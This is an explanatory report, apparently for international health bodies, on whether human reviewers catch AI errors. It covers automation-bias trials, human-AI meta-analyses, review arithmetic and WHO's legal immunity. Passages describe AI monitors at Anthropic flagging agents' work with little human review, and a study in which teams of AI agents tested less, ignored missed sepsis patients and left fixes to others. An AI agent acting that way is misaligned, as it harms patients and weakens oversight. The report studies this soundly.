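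*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) offers some evidence that human review alone is a weak safeguard, drawn from a single AI system in everyday use. People caught about 70% of 22 incidents by looking at the output as its users would see it. Automated tests caught almost none of the failures that produced plausible but false output, and the longest-lasting failures arose between parts that each worked correctly. The developers then built software to recheck every known pattern daily, but it caught none of the four incidents they had held back for testing.

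Twenty-two incidents is a small number, and it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The people who caught them were reading the work, not approving each item as officials. The finding therefore supports keeping people who use the work and can report something odd more than it supports requiring officials to sign off on every item.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, so people may also need to supervise it while it works.

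### AI that checks AI

A second AI could do the reviewing instead. It can read every source in full and does not get tired. It is probably already better at checking each figure in a draft against its source than a person who has three minutes to do it.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. AI models found the first set so easily that the test was useless, so the developers made subtler errors, partly by deleting important information whose absence a careful reviewer should notice. Different models caught surprisingly different errors, which is a strong argument for combining them. If three checkers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 97%:

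1 − 0.3^3 ≈ 0.97

The test did not measure false alarms, which also increase with each added checker. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of sound drafts, the three together flag 27%, and someone has to review them.

A lack of independence between checks can also be hard to see. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, warn that a reviewer and a second model may rely on the same incorrect reference material. If WHO changes the definition of a suspected case in May, and both the drafting tool and the checker use April's version, their agreement does not show that the draft is correct.

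A good checker may also weaken the skills of the staff who back it up. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with a better checker caught 99% of errors while the checker worked, compared with 87% for one with a weaker checker. But the first organisation had stopped giving its staff routine practice. When the checkers failed, its staff caught only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% at the other. The gap shrank to six percentage points after ten periods because the first organisation began rebuilding its staff's skills at once, but there may not be that much time during an outbreak.

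Where AI does most of the checking, people can end up seeing very little of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at the AI company Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. A health body with fewer outputs could check a much larger share, and it should include some that the monitor did not flag.

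### Agents that left safety to each other

AI checkers can also fail as a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine (a project manager and eight coders) on the same jobs. One job was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, when treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500.

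No software could do both. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. But capability did not predict the gap in general. When the job was to build a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

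On the sepsis job, agents in teams tested the finished software less often. When they noticed that it missed patients, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat the problem as somebody else's. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the average gap across models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well for three of the five models. It worked most reliably when the project manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone.

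The sizes of these gaps do not apply to health bodies. All the models came from one company, the goals conflicted by design, and no people took part. The study cannot show how well a human safety lead would do, or how many outbreaks a team of agents would miss.

The problem of divided responsibility probably does carry over. When Gaube and colleagues analysed a hiring system with two human overseers, they found a risk that each would leave problems to the other. A health body that tests its translation, filtering and drafting tools separately may likewise have nobody who checks whether a cholera report gets through all three intact. It should name someone to test the whole chain. She would need the equivalent of the coder's right to change any file, or she would only be another person to blame. That authority could be difficult to arrange if each tool belongs to a different supplier.

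### What an institution should show before it relies on a reviewer

Green would assume that human review does not work until the institution proves otherwise. An institution can test its reviewers by planting errors in drafts, such as a ministry's briefs, but the result covers only the kinds of error planted. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for rare letters on a screen. Extra trials with known targets helped them find more of the real targets, but mainly the letters that appeared most often in the extra trials.

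Many countries require airports to project images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* reports that screeners recognise some of these images as artificial, which could inflate their scores. A health body could avoid this when testing its reviewers by planting mistakes that its tools have made before, such as leaving out the word "not".

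It should also count false alarms. To combine the two counts, Gan and Gan use a standard measure, d′, where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(share of flawed drafts rejected) − z(share of sound drafts rejected)

Suppose one officer rejects 80% of flawed drafts and 10% of sound ones, while another rejects 90% of flawed drafts and 40% of sound ones. The second officer catches more flawed drafts but is worse at telling flawed from sound, as measured by d′ (about 1.5, compared with 2.1 for the first). If each officer read 100 flawed and 100 sound drafts, the margin of error would be about as large as the difference between their d′ scores, so smaller tests cannot reliably rank individual reviewers.

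Override rates are easier to collect but also easier to misread. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. But if 50 of 1,000 drafts are seriously wrong and an officer overrides 50, she may have found 45 of the errors, or only five while rejecting 45 sound drafts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends examining the reasons for rejections and reviewing individual cases alongside the rate.

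Time per case shows whether a proper review was possible. If reviews usually take far less time than a competent officer needs, incentives may be the cause. For example, if an approval takes two minutes and an override takes 40, an officer with a daily target has a good reason to approve. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), overriding should not harm the careers of people whose managers measure output.

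Finally, the institution should compare the officer with the alternatives, for example by giving the same drafts to her and to a second AI and seeing which catches more errors at the same rate of false alarms. Some of the errors should be detectable only with news that is not in the drafts, such as the nurses' strike, because catching these may be what she does best. If she still adds nothing, the institution should give her more time, better sources or a different job before it asks for her signature.

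## What a human reviewer adds, according to the experiments

Experiments can test whether a reviewer catches the AI's errors, whether she and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or whether she does better with the AI than without it. These comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a doctor alone gets 70 of 100 diagnoses right, an AI alone gets 90, and the two together get 80. A clinic that compared only the doctor's results with and without the AI would see ten more correct diagnoses and call this a success, even though the AI alone would have got another ten right. Most of the experiments come from medicine, where researchers can usually establish the right answer.

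### Catching wrong advice

In an early test by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. An error rate of 30% is much higher than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures may not apply to a real product.

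Doctors do better with language models, but wrong advice still misleads them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

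The average understates the effect of the wrong advice, because half of the recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound ones, accuracy fell by about 28 points on the three cases with wrong advice. On the same assumption, the physicians put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62% of the cases with wrong advice and about 90% of those with sound advice, so they resisted many of the errors, though far from all. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

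*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a second trial. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which again gave wrong advice in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a score and a traffic light that showed how far to trust the recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the score and the light, so AI was checking AI while a person made the decision. This check, too, would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

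Citations are a less reliable guide. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians with and without a model's advice. When physicians had the right answer and the model contradicted it, they kept their answer 65% of the time overall, 92% when the model gave no supporting citation, and 35% when it gave one. When physicians had been wrong and the model's advice was correct, they accepted it 77% of the time with a citation and 34% without. Citations made physicians more trusting in general, but no better at telling good advice from bad. A WHO employee checking a briefing note may be least likely to question the paragraphs with references.

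Some results are more favourable to reviewers. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists said that 6.5% of a medical model's answers contained clinically significant invented details. They usually spotted these, and they made fewer errors overall with the model's help. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out invented details they missed. They also described many of the details as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

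The rate of harm was even lower in a lung pathology trial. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. But that total includes observations in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in 5% of observations, the pathologists adopted about one in 22 of its errors. If it was wrong in only 1%, they adopted more than one in five. A low rate of harm may therefore be due more to the AI's accuracy than to the reviewer's alertness.

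The results probably vary partly with how easily the reviewer can verify the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred more to an algorithm when its output was harder to corroborate, and in which trainees and non-specialists accepted more of its errors.

### A person with AI against AI alone

A reviewer who catches some of an AI's errors may also reject correct outputs, so testing whether she helps requires a comparison with the AI working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that made this comparison. The same researchers have since built a version in which AI agents find new studies, extract the numbers and update the result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that version's findings as of October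 2026.

Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.5 means the average member of one group would score better than about 69% of the other.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly older kinds | Generative AI only |
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
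| Person with AI, compared with the better of person or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

AI helped people in both analyses, but people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The two analyses share very few studies, so their agreement is good evidence that the pattern is real and persisted after language models arrived.

The comparison is slightly biased against combining a person with an AI. If the two are equally good, chance will make one of them look better in any given experiment, and the analysts then use that one as the standard. An institution also has to choose before it knows whether the person or the AI is better. The averages cover very different tasks, from spotting fake reviews to writing, so they are weak evidence about any one use.

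In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, whether combining people with AI helped depended most on which was better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which they cite, shows both patterns. People identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, but together they managed 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to trust themselves. If so, the case for a human reviewer weakens as AI improves, unless the reviewer knows something the AI does not.

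How people and AI share the work also seems to matter. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task into parts beforehand. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In an outbreak team, software could compare every figure in a draft with its source while the epidemiologist telephones the province instead of rereading what the software has checked.

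Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result. When participants saw the AI's explanations and later learned whether each answer was right, the person and the AI together tended to do better than either alone. When they saw explanations without feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two. This could explain why findings on explanations are so inconsistent, but no one has yet confirmed it with an experiment designed to test it. Most outbreak analysts eventually find out whether a signal was real, while someone who approves translations may never hear about her mistakes.

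Trials with doctors show the same gap. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The physicians with access to GPT-4 therefore gained about two of the 16 points they could have gained by copying its answers.

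*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which doctors did benefit from the AI. In one, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores for managing patients' care, although they took longer. In the other, published in 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctor. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

### 83% against 36%

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison in *Science* between physicians and its AI system, MAI-DxO. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical cases from emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians scored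 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes the simulation. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model with the full case file reveals only what those questions or tests would uncover, and it invents plausible results for tests the real patient never had. Another model grades the final diagnosis. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. One of them looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests of little value.

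This is strong evidence that the AI solves such cases better than a generalist, but it doesn't tell us how well doctors would supervise the AI, because none reviewed its diagnoses. The scores do show that reviewing them would be hard. A physician who replaced the AI's diagnosis with her own whenever they disagreed would lower accuracy from 83% to 36%. To improve on 83%, she would have to recognise the AI's mistakes in cases that she mostly could not solve herself.

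A supervising physician might have an advantage in a hospital that the simulation removes. In the simulation, the model that reveals the findings always answers accurately and from a complete file, whereas real patients forget things and real records contain mistakes. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will test the AI under more realistic conditions but, from this description, will not test a physician who supervises it.

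### Help in real clinics

Many places have no doctor to compare with the AI, only a health worker who might do better with its help. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried for years to give its clinicians this kind of help. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the company began with reminders based on fixed rules, which could not handle the variety of patients, and then turned to language models. Its current tool, AI Consult, reads the record during a visit and warns the clinician if something looks wrong. The AI is therefore the reviewer, and the clinician decides whether to act on its warnings.

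*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a 2025 randomised trial of AI Consult, a clinical decision support tool, at 16 clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. About half of the officers had AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The officers with the tool had more patients at some clinics and fewer at others. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the tool led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool cost four cents a patient and did not noticeably lengthen visits.

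Expert reviewers rated the notes of officers who had AI higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. But the trial found no difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, or in how they treated high blood pressure or malnutrition. The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* therefore somewhat overstates the findings, because the clearest improvement was in what officers wrote down.

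In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers saw patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. They wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician examined the same patients independently and later rated both versions without knowing which was which. The study covered 660 visits, of which 491 had properly blinded ratings.

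The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory results were mixed. Because of the model, health workers dropped some malaria tests that would have been negative, but added tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative.

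When an international health body evaluates AI, someone in Geneva who rates AI-assisted country reports is in the same position as the academic doctors, and may rate a report highly because it reads well. A person who was in the district the report describes would be a better evaluator.

The two studies also show how people used the advice. In Kano, the model made almost four recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly more likely than chance to choose those that brought their plan closer to the physician's. At Penda, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 20%, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The experts thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28% of cases. The main problem at Penda was therefore probably that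 officers underused good advice rather than accepted bad advice. However, the experts worked from records, and officers may have known things about their patients that they did not write down.

AI advice can save lives if it gives doctors information that they could not see themselves and can act on. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which software read heart tracings and warned the responsible physician about patients at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference of seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The benefit was mainly among patients whom the software had classed as high-risk. The doctors only had to look at the patient again, without having to judge whether the software had read the tracing correctly.

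### Ranking health data at Delphi

The experiment closest to an outbreak analyst's work comes from Delphi, the group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects health statistics from across the United States. Its reviewers check up to five million data points a day for unusual values, which may indicate an outbreak or a reporting error. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) describe how they first tried automatic alerts, which produced tens of thousands of warnings a day. The reviewers gave up on the alerts and looked at whatever seemed interesting, for example because it had been in the news. They missed important events, particularly in smaller regions.

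The new system replaces alerts with a ranking. Software scores each value by how far it departs from what recent data suggest, and reviewers start with the highest scores. For each item, they can compare a county with its neighbours and its state, then record what kind of event it is and how serious. They stop when the items no longer seem worth reviewing. Unlike an alert threshold, the ranking does not need constant adjustment, and on a quiet day reviewers can see that even the highest scores are low.

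Joshi and colleagues consulted five health departments before building the system and concluded that a fully automatic version was unacceptable, partly because software can lack context that a reviewer has. If a new policy changes how hospitals count admissions, the figures may jump overnight, and software could take several days to adapt. A reviewer who knows about the policy can dismiss the jump at once. Users also wanted a person to verify every output for liability reasons, and they feared that an opaque system would overlook their regions, because earlier methods had tended to neglect places with small numbers.

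Over a three-month test, reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as they had by manual inspection. They recorded up to 49 in a session, compared with one or two before. They were also about five times as fast as with an earlier version that showed the same kind of ranking on a bare page, which means much of the gain came from the maps, filters and comparisons around the AI. Reviewers spent more time on each item as the researchers added these features, which suggests that the reviewers were not simply clicking faster. They also noticed wider patterns, such as repeated jumps in respiratory illness across several parts of Puerto Rico.

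The test had only three reviewers, and the researchers introduced the features one after another, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Many of the recorded events were faults in the data, not outbreaks, and nobody counted the outbreaks that the ranking placed too low for anyone to see. The study shows that AI made the reviewers much more productive, but it can't show how much the reviewers added to the AI, because a fully automatic version was never an option and so there was nothing to compare them with.

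### When review removes more errors than it adds

The effect of review on accuracy depends on how often the tool is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct outputs she spoils. Take a tool that is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct outputs:

- Errors removed: 50 × 0.40 = 20
- Errors added: 950 × 0.03 = 28.5

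After her review there are 58 or 59 errors instead of 50. She looks careful by most standards, since she leaves 97% of the correct outputs alone, but there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. If *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors she corrects and *f* the share of correct outputs she spoils, review reduces the number of errors only when:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

At an error rate of 5%, she has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. This reviewer is only about 13 times as likely. She would break even if she corrected 57% of the errors, or if she spoiled only 2.1% of the correct outputs. With her present abilities, she is useful only when the tool is wrong more than about 7% of the time:

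| Tool's error rate | Errors before review | Removed | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 28 | 70 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 30 | 36 |

A reviewer who was valuable when the institution bought the tool can therefore become harmful after the supplier improves it, even if she keeps working in the same way. In practice she would probably come to trust the tool and overturn fewer of its outputs, but then she would also catch fewer errors.

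The 40% is plausible, and is in the upper part of the range for the radiologists who saw wrong suggestions. Researchers less often report the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, but the study of 46 physicians allows an estimate. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they kept their own answer 36% of the time. Unaided, they were right in 71% of cases. If their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, and the model was right 95% of the time, then in 1,000 cases they would correct about 23 of its 50 errors and reject about 99 of its correct answers. On these assumptions, such physicians improve the result only if the model is right less than about 81% of the time. The mistakes probably overlap, since some questions are hard for everyone, and physicians would presumably defer more to a model that they knew was right 95% of the time.

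Counting errors also treats them all as equally harmful. The reviewer in the main example is still worth having if each error she removes would do at least 1.43 times as much harm as each error she adds. That is likely when the tool's errors are missed outbreaks and hers are false alerts that a ministry can clear up with a phone call, but unlikely when she blocks genuine alerts to stop false ones.

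Two changes to her job could make her useful even if all errors are equally bad. First, she could return doubtful outputs for a second check instead of overturning them, so her 28 or 29 mistaken rejections would mostly cause delay. Second, she could review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose a second AI picks out 100 of the 1,000 outputs, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. She would correct 12 errors and spoil about two correct outputs, leaving 40 errors, while doing a tenth of the work. The error rate among the 900 outputs she doesn't see would be 2.2%, so reviewing them would do more harm than good. Someone should still sample them to measure that rate.

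Human review can reduce errors overall and still take too much time. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer removes 13 more errors than she adds. If each review takes five minutes, she works more than six hours for each error avoided. That much work is justified to prevent a wrong dose in a national protocol, but not a typing mistake in a newsletter.

An institution can find out whether its reviewer reduces the number of errors without knowing how many errors its tool makes. It needs to record each output before and after review, and have an independent expert judge only the outputs the reviewer changed. If more than half of the changes with a clear verdict were improvements, the reviewer is reducing the number of errors. In the main example, only 20 of the reviewer's 48 or 49 changes per 1,000 cases would be improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a problem of that size, the institution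 would need about 250 changes, or a little over 5,000 cases. A busy translation desk could collect these in a few months. A team that drafts two risk assessments a week would need about 50 years, so it would have to use test cases.

### Work that the trials leave out

Hardly any trials cover the distinctive work of international health bodies, such as drafting guidelines, assessing the risk of an outbreak, or reviewing the output of several AI tools at once. Even within medicine, most randomised evidence on language models comes from written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. The trials are also too short to show whether reviewers lose their skills, which the colonoscopy studies tried to measure.

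People and AI may work together better on drafting than on diagnosis. In the 2024 analysis, combinations slightly outperformed the better of the two alone at creating content (*g* = 0.19), though this could be due to chance, and did significantly worse at choosing between options (−0.27). Writing a guideline involves both tasks, so an official and an AI may explain a treatment more clearly together than either would alone, but the official's choice of which treatment to recommend looks more like the decisions at which combinations do badly.

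Risk assessment is harder to study because the right answer is often unclear. If an officer rates the risk of cross-border spread as high and no spread follows, she may have been wrong, or the ministries may have prevented it by acting on her warning. Researchers would need many assessments to tell whether an assessor was skilled or lucky.

The existing results probably overstate what a reviewer adds to a chain of AI tools. In almost all the trials with written cases, the doctor could read the same case as the AI and form her own opinion. An analyst at the end of a chain may see only a summary of a translation of a transcript. Twenty-two physicians with the full case still let many planted errors through, and an analyst without the original report will probably do worse.

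WHO could run a suitable trial with signals that it has already investigated. It might take 300 reports from the past year, half of which turned out to be real outbreaks, and run the original broadcasts and articles through its transcription, translation, ranking and summary tools. Some analysts would see only the final summaries, others would also see the originals, and a third group would work from the originals without AI. The researchers would also record what the AI recommended before anyone reviewed it. The reports would have to be more recent than the models' training data, so that the models could not rely on information about the outbreaks from training. Each analyst should receive reports from regions she did not cover at the time. Analysts would also be more alert than usual because half of the sample would be real outbreaks, so WHO would need to mix some of the same reports into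 the normal feed and measure how many they catch there.

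## Who answers when an international health body's AI is wrong

Analysts would miss some outbreaks in any realistic trial. When they miss one in ordinary work, people who could have been warned may die, and their families may ask who is responsible.

Suppose a supplier updates the software that categorises reports in EIOS, WHO's outbreak-scanning system, and the new version no longer recognises disease names in one local language. The next day, a radio station reports in that language that seven people at a mining camp have died of a bleeding fever. The report gets no disease tag, so the analyst on duty at WHO never sees it. Nine days later, a laboratory confirms Marburg virus. A woman whose husband died of the disease wants an explanation.

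### From the analyst to the member states

The analyst had nothing to judge and broke no rule, so WHO has no grounds to discipline her. She may still get the blame as the person nearest to the failure, because her name is on the duty roster.

Her supervisor, who was short of staff, had decided that nobody would sample the reports the filters discard. The department that runs the system had relied on the supplier's own tests and accepted the update without testing it in each language. Those reasons make each decision easy to defend, but the decisions did more to cause the miss than anything the analyst did. The supervisor and the department answer to their managers, and ultimately to the Director-General.

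The supplier answers to WHO under its contract, which gives the widow no rights. The Director-General answers to the member states, which can question her, change her budget and choose her successor. The member states answer to nobody outside their own countries for how they govern WHO, even if they refused to pay for testing. The government of the affected country had its own duty to detect the outbreak, and its law may allow the widow to sue the health ministry. The ministry is probably the easiest party to sue, although it had no control over the update.

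### What WHO's immunity covers

The *1947 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies*, a treaty reproduced by the Centre for International Law, makes WHO and its property immune from "every form of legal process" unless WHO expressly waives immunity in a particular case. A waiver does not extend to enforcement, so even if WHO waived immunity and a court ordered it to pay the widow, the court could not seize its money. Officials, including the analyst and her supervisor, are immune for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Each agency specifies which categories of staff count as officials, so a consultant may lack the protection that an employee has.

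For AI, the rules on documents matter almost as much. No authority may search WHO's premises, and any documents WHO owns or holds are inviolable wherever they are. The supplier has no immunity under the Convention, so the widow could try to sue it. But if the logs on the supplier's server belong to WHO, a court probably could not make the supplier hand them over, and she might never learn what the update did.

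She would also have to prove that the missed report caused her husband's death. Suppose cases double every six days, and the total is proportional to the number of cases when the response begins. A nine-day delay then makes the outbreak 2.8 times as large, so a prompt alert would have prevented about 65% of the cases. After a five-day delay, the outbreak is 1.8 times as large, and a prompt alert would have prevented 44%. If a court asks only whether the delay more likely than not caused a given case, and nobody knows how each person caught the virus, every family could win after a nine-day delay because the share of preventable cases is above 50%, but no family could win after a five-day delay.

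Section 31 of the Convention requires each agency to provide appropriate ways to settle disputes over contracts and other private-law matters outside the courts. WHO's employees can take their disputes to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), and commercial contracts can provide for arbitration. An outsider harmed by an agency's work may struggle to get compensation. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, the UN refused to consider victims' claims for compensation, saying that this would mean reviewing political and policy matters. US courts then upheld the UN's immunity, which comes from a separate treaty with similar rules.

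Immunity also depends on the country. The 1947 treaty applies where governments have accepted it, and the United States has not. In 2022 a US appeals court allowed Cuban doctors to pursue part of a lawsuit against PAHO, which is based in Washington, over its handling of payments for a programme that sent them to Brazil. The court treated moving money for a fee as a commercial activity, for which US law gives no immunity. A free outbreak alert would be much harder to describe as commercial.

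### The EU's duty of human oversight

Immunity from legal process does not exempt WHO from the law, so it may have duties under national or EU law that no outside authority can enforce without its consent. The EU's AI Act is the most relevant example, because it contains an explicit duty of human oversight and WHO has its epidemic-intelligence hub in Berlin.

*Article 2* of the Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI, as well as those elsewhere whose AI produces output for use in the EU. It exempts international organisations only for law-enforcement and judicial cooperation, which implies that the Act can otherwise apply to them. An inspector checking WHO's compliance would still need WHO's permission to enter its buildings or read its logs.

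The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject it and stop the system. This provides much of the information and authority that a meaningful human role needs, but the article does not mention time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce. A supplier that warns a ministry about automation bias still cannot stop the ministry from giving one person 140 summaries to clear in two hours.

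Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed its planned start in August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems comply.

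Even then, it probably would not help the widow. Neither outbreak detection nor guideline translation appears to be on the list of high-risk uses. Software that calculates a patient's dose could come under the Act as a medical device, but a mistranslated page that gives the wrong dose probably would not, although it could do the same harm.

WHO's immunity does not extend to the companies and ministries it works with. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) warns that, under the EU AI Act's rule on output, a single piece of AI-generated content made in India and shared on social media in the EU could bring its original supplier under the Act. A company outside the EU that ranks outbreak reports for an analyst in Paris might therefore be covered too, though it would have few obligations unless its system is high-risk. According to *Recital 23*, the Act should also apply to the EU's own institutions,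 which include the Joint Research Centre, WHO's partner in building EIOS.

A ministry in the EU remains responsible for how it uses a tool from WHO. If the tool were high-risk, some of the oversight features would have to come from WHO as the supplier, but no regulator could compel WHO to add them. Ministries elsewhere have the same problem under their own national laws. They should get written commitments from WHO before they depend on a tool, because they will have little leverage afterwards.

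### Rules and inspectors inside the UN system

The UN system has its own ethical principles for AI, which include human oversight and accountability. The heads of UN organisations endorsed them in September 2022, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). UNESCO and the UN Secretariat's technology office led the drafting, and based the principles on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. After a meeting in October 2023, the UN set up a task force on its own use of AI, which then worked on a model policy for UN organisations. One reason for the task force, according to the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination (2025), is that agencies building AI separately may duplicate each other's work.

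A model policy is a template, so WHO staff have to follow it only where WHO has put it into its own rules. The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Is it binding? | Who can start a complaint or review? | What is public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN principles and model policy | No outside body enforces them | They create no complaints body | The texts |
| WHO's rules on AI for its workforce | Yes, for staff and contractors | Managers, or anyone who reports a breach | A summary and the list of permitted uses |
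| WHO's internal audit and investigations | Managers decide how to act on the findings | Auditors choose topics; anyone can report misconduct | An annual report to member states |
| Joint Inspection Unit | WHO can reject its recommendations | UN organisations and inspectors propose reviews | Reports, and how many recommendations each body accepts |
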